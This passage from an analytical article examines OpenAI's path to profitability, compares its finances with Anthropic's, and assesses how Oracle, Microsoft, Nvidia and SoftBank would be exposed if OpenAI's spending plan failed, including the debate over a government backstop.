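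Assuming a longer delay between research and the profit it produces makes OpenAI look much better, because its research spending has grown so fast. Gross profit in 2026 should be about twice what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, so someone who thinks research takes two years to pay off could argue that OpenAI is already recovering its spending. A two-year delay is plausible for general knowledge about how to build models, but less so for the models themselves, which OpenAI replaces within months.

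### Does revenue follow computing capacity?

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has a different argument for spending more. She writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". The company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. In all three years, annualized revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt. Friar believes that more computing in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

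Three yearly figures are weak evidence that more computing brings in more revenue, because any two things that triple every year will appear to move together. Friar also writes that revenue pays for the next round of computing, so revenue must explain some of the growth in computing. And roughly half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 went to research, which doesn't serve customers directly.

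The sudden recovery in OpenAI's growth in the third quarter of 2026 doesn't fit the pattern very well either, since its capacity probably didn't change that abruptly.

The high prices Anthropic paid for short-term computing are better evidence that a shortage of capacity can limit sales, because a company would be unlikely to pay so much extra unless it expected customers to use the capacity.

But OpenAI would not become profitable just because its revenue grew in proportion to its computing capacity. The chip analyst Dylan Patel puts the cost of computing at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar figure of $15 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion per gigawatt would at best cover the computing and leave nothing for staff. If revenue and costs per gigawatt stayed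 the same, doubling OpenAI's capacity would double its revenue and roughly double its losses.

To make a profit, OpenAI needs more revenue from each megawatt of computing capacity. Patel says this is already happening. OpenAI once lost money running GPT-4 on older Nvidia chips, but its newer models bring in much more than the cost of the capacity they use. Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. If half of OpenAI's capacity served customers in 2025, that half brought in about $20 million per megawatt, also more than it cost. The other half, used for research, would account for most of the difference between the profit from serving customers and the company's actual results.

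### Prices, training and free users

Rivals could force prices down before OpenAI's models earn enough to make the company profitable. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen 3.5-35B, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Qwen matches Claude on some benchmarks and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. Dubach also cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of any given level of performance falls about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a company can't rely on revenue from an old model for long.

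So far, though, customers have kept paying for the best models. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.7, and the LessWrong discussion cites an estimate that its gross margin was above 70%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. A company with a clearly better model can apparently afford falling prices.

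The usual objection to the per-model argument is that staying ahead requires more training. Dubach argues that a company that stops training will soon face free models that are just as good. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, which supports the objection. Anthropic seems to agree with it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as claiming in its stock market filing that it will lose to rivals unless AI speeds up its own research.

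OpenAI can keep training models and still become profitable, but its revenue has to grow faster than its training costs. In 2025 its costs beyond the direct cost of serving customers were $26.5 billion, or about $2 for every dollar of revenue. Most of that was research. In February 2026 OpenAI planned for 2030 revenue of about $282 billion, a gross margin of at most 67% and a cash surplus of $39 billion. That would leave up to $150 billion for research and the other costs in that category, or 53 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI could therefore spend more than five times as much on them as it did in 2025 and still meet the plan, as long as revenue grew more than 20-fold.

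The reply's arithmetic is reasonable, but it assumes that rivals will let OpenAI spend a shrinking share of its revenue on research. Sevilla and colleagues suggest some ways this could happen. The market might settle into a few companies charging high prices, each company might specialize, or models might learn so much about a customer's work that switching is inconvenient. The steep price cuts of 2026 suggest that the market has not reached that point.

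OpenAI also can't adjust its spending quickly, because it has to order capacity long before it knows its revenue. In an interview covered by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that building and reserving a data center takes one to two years, and that a company that bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and then earned $800 billion would have no way to protect itself.

Free users are an easier problem to solve. Serving them took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference in 2025 and cost about $4 billion, or roughly $5 for each free user at the end of the year. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI projected advertising revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and as much as $15 in 2030. Ad sales were running at a little over $1 per user in August. But $15 would cover the cost even if serving each free user became nearly three times as expensive, and OpenAI can also limit what people get for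 free.

### Amazon and Uber lost much less

Supporters of AI companies often note that Amazon and Uber lost money for years before they became profitable. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) draws a more cautious comparison with Amazon, which attracted customers with low prices and free shipping but eventually had to charge enough to cover its costs. Axios expects the same of AI companies.

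OpenAI's operating losses from the start of 2025 to September 2026 came to about $56 billion. Uber accumulated a smaller deficit, $32.5 billion, over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Amazon's accumulated deficit was only about $3 billion at the end of 2002, the year before its first annual profit.

OpenAI's revenue has grown about threefold a year, and the company loses less per dollar of revenue than it used to, so larger losses don't by themselves make it a worse business. The size of the losses matters mainly because OpenAI needs investors to keep supplying enormous sums until it makes a profit, while Uber and Amazon needed much less to survive.

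What each company spent the money on may matter more. Amazon built warehouses that lasted for years, and Uber built a network of drivers and passengers that a rival would have struggled to copy. OpenAI has gained a huge number of users, but it spent much of its money on models it has already replaced. People also remember Amazon and Uber because they survived, while many other companies lost money for years and then failed.

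### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is a better comparison because it sells similar products and has to train models just as often. It published its accounts in October 2026, before listing on the stock market, and published its third-quarter results on 2 November. The table, in billions of dollars, combines OpenAI's results with figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) and Nolan.

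| 2026 | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Total costs | 10.6 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.97 | −0.57 | −13.5 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | +2.2 | +2.5 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's operating result went from a profit to a $567 million loss in the third quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Its adjusted profit, which excludes stock compensation and the donation charge, rose slightly.

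Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or 4 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost $1.57 per dollar over the same period. Anthropic also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, according to Mowshowitz, even though it reported a net loss of more than $80 billion. As with OpenAI, most of that net loss came from a rise in the value of investors' rights.

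In 2025 Anthropic told investors that it would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI, Fortune reported. It made its first operating profit ahead of that forecast, in the second quarter of 2026, because revenue grew 144% in three months, much faster than costs. In the third quarter revenue grew 47% and costs grew 65%, and the profit disappeared. Tern's profit would disappear too if its training bill began to grow faster than its sales.

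### How comparable are the two companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI count cloud partners' sales differently because they have different views of who the seller is. Anthropic regards itself as the seller, while OpenAI treated Microsoft as the seller on Azure, according to The Decoder. OpenAI therefore counted only the 20 cents it received from each dollar of those sales, as Semafor also reports.

Counting partner sales the same way for both companies narrows the revenue gap but doesn't close it. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Anthropic's revenue would be 6% to 10% lower if it counted only its own share of those sales. Its third-quarter revenue would then be between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion, still more than 1.5 times OpenAI's. If OpenAI instead counted partner sales in full, its annualized revenue would rise by as much as $8 billion,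 or $2 billion a quarter, according to Semafor's source.

The choice of method doesn't change operating profit, but gross margin depends on where a company records the provider's cut. Anthropic records it under sales and marketing, so its reported gross margin is higher than if it counted the cut as a direct cost of serving customers.

The two companies also calculate adjusted profit slightly differently. Both exclude stock compensation, but Anthropic also excludes its donation charge. Including that charge would reduce its adjusted profit for the third quarter to about $500 million, or 3% of revenue. The remaining difference between its adjusted and operating results suggests stock compensation of about $1.1 billion for the quarter, compared with $2.6 billion at OpenAI. Operating results are more comparable because they include both costs, and by that measure Anthropic did about $13 billion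 better than OpenAI.

### What Anthropic's results mean for OpenAI

Anthropic's results are strong evidence that the most advanced AI models can cover their costs. In the second quarter, the company's revenue covered its spending on computing, staff and research on future models, with almost $1 billion left over.

OpenAI would need more than Anthropic's sales to make a profit. If it had matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and its costs had stayed at $23.5 billion, it would still have lost $6.5 billion. The loss would actually have been larger, because serving the extra customers costs money. Lower revenue therefore explains at most about half of the difference between the two companies' results. The rest comes from OpenAI spending more, partly on free users and stock compensation but probably mostly on research and computing.

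OpenAI and Anthropic also compete for many of the same business customers, so Anthropic's success is partly a reason to doubt OpenAI's forecasts. OpenAI could win some of those customers back, as it seems to have done in the third quarter, but cutting prices to do so reduces what it earns on each sale.

Anthropic's profits are not secure either, and one profitable quarter doesn't show whether it or OpenAI can pay for what they have ordered. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It expects this long-term capacity to replace the expensive computing it now rents at short notice. But Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to justify such commitments, and that slower growth in the third quarter might mean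 demand is leveling off.

Investors were willing to take that risk. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, compared with the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in its latest funding round. Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It can afford to keep training larger models and cutting prices, which will make it harder for OpenAI to stop increasing its own spending on training.

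## Who else would lose if the plan failed?

Oracle and SoftBank would probably lose the most relative to their size. Oracle is building data centers to fulfill a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, and SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI shares, partly with borrowed money. Microsoft sells OpenAI a lot of computing but could withstand losing it as a customer. Nvidia has promised to invest in OpenAI and to back one of its largest data center projects. OpenAI says it does not want government guarantees for its own data centers, but it has asked for tax credits and loans to help pay for the industry's data centers.

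### Oracle

Oracle had $664 billion of contracted future revenue in October 2026 (Mark, 2026, *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*). OpenAI's five-year contract would be about 45% of that if nearly all of the contract is still to be paid. Oracle expects only 13% of the total, or about $86 billion, to become revenue within a year, so most of OpenAI's payments are probably due later, when its finances are much harder to predict.

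Oracle has to build the data centers before it can collect most of that money. In November it said it had secured all the capital it needs for its current round of AI investment, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts Over $300 Billion OpenAI Computing Deal* (Scott, 2026). It had already sold $20 billion of new shares, and it capped further fundraising through fiscal 2030 at $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt. The cap excludes refinancing of existing debt.

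Some of Oracle's customers also pay in advance or supply their own hardware. If OpenAI is one of them, this could help explain why its cash burn in 2026 is larger than its adjusted losses.

Oracle's announcement covers whether it can finish the buildings, but not whether OpenAI can pay to use them. Oracle expects to start bringing in more cash than it spends in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028). Without new funding, OpenAI could run out of money between February 2028 and January 2029. Oracle's target of more than $30 billion in free cash flow in fiscal 2029 therefore depends heavily on OpenAI raising more money.

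### Microsoft

Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, or about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also $10 billion, so its bills from Microsoft were about as large as its revenue, and it had to pay its other costs with investors' money.

These sales are growing fast. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). OpenAI's unpaid bills from Microsoft rose from $6 billion at the end of June to $7.2 billion at the end of September. The September figure equals a little over two months of purchases, which isn't an alarming delay for a large customer, but Microsoft could lose much of that money if OpenAI failed suddenly.

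Microsoft has far more at stake in future sales. At the end of September, it had $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, which would be 37% of that total, or less if OpenAI has already used some of them. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis that traced about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

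Microsoft as a whole depends on OpenAI much less than its AI business does. The company's operating profit for the quarter was $45.9 billion. If it had lost all its revenue from OpenAI and its costs had stayed the same, its operating profit would still have been about $36 billion.

Microsoft has also risked little cash on OpenAI's shares relative to their value. By the end of 2025 it had paid in $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library. Its stake of about 25% would be worth roughly $213 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Most of what Microsoft could lose on the shares is therefore an unrealized gain.

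### Nvidia

Nvidia could lose money on OpenAI as both a shareholder and a backer of the Ohio site. Its $30 billion commitment from the March round would buy about 3.5% of OpenAI at that round's valuation, and it has agreed to back the first phase of the site with up to $105 billion. If OpenAI couldn't pay the rent there, Nvidia might have to cover part of the shortfall while its OpenAI shares lost value.

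Nvidia would also sell fewer chips. Much of OpenAI's demand for Nvidia's chips comes through the companies that rent it computers. Oracle, for example, is preparing to install Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems in data centers for OpenAI. If OpenAI cut its spending, Oracle could cancel orders with Nvidia.

### SoftBank

SoftBank paid the last $10 billion of its latest $30 billion investment on 1 October 2026, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank has now invested a total of $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI.

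In March, SoftBank arranged a bridge loan of up to $40 billion to pay for its latest investment in OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). A bridge loan is a short-term loan used until the borrower finds longer-term funding. SoftBank borrowed $10 billion under it to pay the July installment, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

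In September SoftBank announced that it was repaying bridge loans early. That month it also obtained a two-year loan of $11.9 billion from around 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). If SoftBank used the new loan to repay the bridge loans, it gained time but did not reduce its debt.

SoftBank's average purchase price values OpenAI at about $500 billion. At the March valuation of $852 billion, its stake would be worth about $111 billion. OpenAI's value would have to fall 41% from that level before SoftBank's shares were worth less than it paid for them.

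A smaller fall would still hurt SoftBank, which counts changes in the value of its OpenAI shares as profit or loss. Gains on OpenAI drove its net profit of $11.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI's value halved from the March level, SoftBank would lose about $55 billion on paper, nearly five times that quarter's profit.

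SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) also mentions the company's policy on how large its debt should be relative to the value of its holdings. A fall in OpenAI's value would raise that ratio even if SoftBank borrowed nothing more, so SoftBank might have to sell other investments to lower it. JCR, a Japanese credit rating agency, was concerned enough about the risk to say in March that it would watch OpenAI's business closely (*SoftBank Group Announces Follow-on Investment in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank's developer, SB Energy, is also building data centers for OpenAI, so SoftBank could lose a major tenant along with the value of its shares.

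### When a supplier is also an investor

People often describe OpenAI's deals with suppliers that also invest in it as circular, because the suppliers' money comes back to them as sales. The best-known example is the September 2025 plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. Warren wrote that Nvidia's promise would fund a large part of OpenAI's purchase.

The money can also pass through a third company. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI pays that money to Oracle for computing, and Oracle spends $6 billion of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia then owns shares in OpenAI and has $6 billion more in revenue, although nobody has yet paid to use anything the chips produce.

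Critics say such sales make demand look stronger than it is, because the seller supplied some of the money. The deals also tie the companies together, and Scott reports that analysts worry a slowdown in demand could hurt chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers at the same time. Warren cites an article by the investor Tomasz Tunguz that compares Nvidia's investments with the telecom bubble. Around 2000, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent customers money to buy their products. When those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the sales.

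The usual defense of suppliers funding OpenAI's chip purchases is that this is ordinary vendor finance. Carmakers lend people money to buy cars, and those sales are still considered real. OpenAI uses the chips it pays for and sells what they produce. If its customers eventually pay enough to cover the cost, it matters little that a supplier provided the money at the start.

The comparison with car loans is imperfect because a carmaker can repossess the car if the buyer stops paying, whereas shareholders in a failed company get money back only after it has paid its lenders and suppliers. Nvidia therefore takes more risk by buying OpenAI's shares than it would by lending OpenAI money against the chips.

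Still, suppliers' investments don't explain most of OpenAI's purchases. By the end of 2025 Microsoft had invested $11.7 billion in OpenAI over several years, less than half of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Most of the money OpenAI spent at Microsoft must have come from customers and other investors. OpenAI also kept expanding after Nvidia replaced its $100 billion plan with a much smaller investment.

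The criticism may matter more as the newer deals take effect. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the March round, and Nvidia's support for the Ohio site is in addition to that.

### If OpenAI bought less computing

If OpenAI cut its purchases, its suppliers could try to rent the computers to someone else. Microsoft would probably find that easiest. Its customers want more Azure capacity than it can supply, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of Microsoft's October results and investor call. Anthropic, which paid high prices for short-term computing in the third quarter, would be another obvious buyer.

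If OpenAI left, Oracle might have to sell the same capacity to other customers at a lower price. Its contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, although the payments are probably smaller at first and larger later. If the new customers paid 30% less, Oracle would receive about $18 billion a year less, which is more than half of the free cash flow it hopes for in fiscal 2029.

Who took the loss would also depend on when OpenAI pulled out. Chips make up much of the cost of an AI data center. Microsoft, for example, spent about three-quarters of its $45.2 billion capital expenditure in the September quarter on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. If OpenAI pulled out before Oracle had bought the chips for a site, Oracle could cancel the order and be left with the land and buildings, and Nvidia would lose the sale. If OpenAI pulled out a year after the chips arrived, Oracle would have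 to find a new customer for aging hardware.

Other companies owe most of the debt. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it by November 2025, according to Financial Times reporting that Warren cites. One partner, CoreWeave, rents out AI computing and has taken on heavy debt, much of it to serve OpenAI.

| If OpenAI stopped paying for | Who would lose first | Could someone else use it? |
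|---|---|---|
| Azure capacity | Microsoft | Yes, while Azure is short of capacity |
| Finished Oracle data centers | Oracle's shareholders, then its lenders | Probably, perhaps at a lower price |
| Oracle sites without chips | Oracle for the buildings, Nvidia for lost sales | Depends on demand when they are ready |
| CoreWeave's data centers | CoreWeave's shareholders, then its lenders | Probably, perhaps at a lower price |
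| The Ohio site | SB Energy, Nvidia and the project's lenders | Hard to judge, since the first part opens by 2028 |

Suppliers' chance of finding other customers would depend on why OpenAI cut back. If OpenAI had lost its customers to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computers and could take over some of OpenAI's. If people and businesses wanted less AI than expected, every AI company would be trying to reduce its orders, and suppliers would have to rent out their computers while prices were falling.

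### The argument over a government backstop

On 5 November 2025, Friar suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make it possible to finance data center chips. She replied "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

Altman tried to undo the damage the next day by writing that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout of AI".

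Warren was not satisfied, because OpenAI had already asked the government for other kinds of help. In March 2025 it had called for tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. On 27 October, nine days before Friar's interview, it asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centers and AI server production. It also proposed grants and loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including the manufacturing of power grid equipment.

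Warren wrote to Sacks in November, asking for a promise not to use taxpayers' money to prop up AI companies. She had received no reply by 28 January 2026, when she wrote to Altman and gave him until 13 February to answer a list of questions. She asked about:

- OpenAI's expected revenue for each year through 2032, and its plan if its models stopped improving
- whether any ChatGPT subscription made a profit
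- what OpenAI had committed to spend over the next twelve months, and whether Friar's remark about "pulling back on investment" applied to deals it had already signed
- what it had discussed with the government about loan guarantees, and how much a guarantee would reduce its borrowing costs
- whether it would share any financial gains from public support with taxpayers.

Leaked documents have since revealed OpenAI's revenue forecasts through 2030 and its total purchase commitments. They do not show how much of those commitments falls due in the next year, or whether any single subscription is profitable.

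The letter's estimate of a $300 billion gap in OpenAI's finances is not very reliable. Warren compared $1.4 trillion of commitments with $1.1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2033, which understates the gap because OpenAI can't spend all its revenue on computing. But she also assumed that revenue would stop growing at $200 billion a year, while OpenAI now forecasts $350 billion for 2030, which would make the gap smaller.

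### A bailout and a tax credit are different things

In a bailout, the government would give or lend OpenAI money after the company got into trouble, or take over its debts. Altman rejected this. A loan guarantee comes earlier, when a project needs to borrow. It may cost nothing, but if a data center's main tenant fails, taxpayers could end up paying for a building that nobody wants to rent.

A tax credit costs the government money even if the plan succeeds. A 35% credit would cost $3.5 billion in tax revenue for each $10 billion of qualifying investment. OpenAI rents its data centers, so it would not usually receive the credit itself, but the owners could pass on some of the saving through lower rent.

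In his statement, Altman ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centers, but Warren points out that he did not clearly rule out loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole. OpenAI could benefit from such support more than almost any other company because it plans to use so much computing. The support could still be reasonable for other purposes. A new transformer factory, for example, would be useful to the power grid even if OpenAI went out of business. Warren calls tax credits and loan guarantees important tools, but objects to using them so that taxpayers bear the risk while investors keep the profit.

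In Ohio, Nvidia has since taken on part of the role that Friar suggested for the government, so Nvidia's shareholders carry risk that might otherwise have fallen on taxpayers.

### Would a failure damage the wider economy?

There is little direct evidence that OpenAI's failure would cause a wider crisis. Warren quotes a warning in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's deals may have created "systemic risk to the U.S. economy", but she does not estimate the damage. OpenAI's partners had borrowed roughly $100 billion by late 2025, which is small compared with the trillions of dollars that American companies owe, though the partners' debt has probably grown since then.

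The known exposures suggest that a failure would put some companies in serious trouble but not others. Microsoft could lose OpenAI and remain very profitable. Oracle and SoftBank are less able to absorb a loss, and their lenders could lose money too. The banks behind SoftBank's September loan lent an average of about $600 million each and would share any loss on it.

A general fall in demand for AI would be much more dangerous than OpenAI's failure alone. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion on capital projects in a single year, and Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion. If they and their competitors cut back together, construction companies, chipmakers and power suppliers would lose business, and lenders would have trouble finding new tenants for unfinished data centers. OpenAI's failure could help start such a downturn by frightening investors, or it could be one result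 of it.
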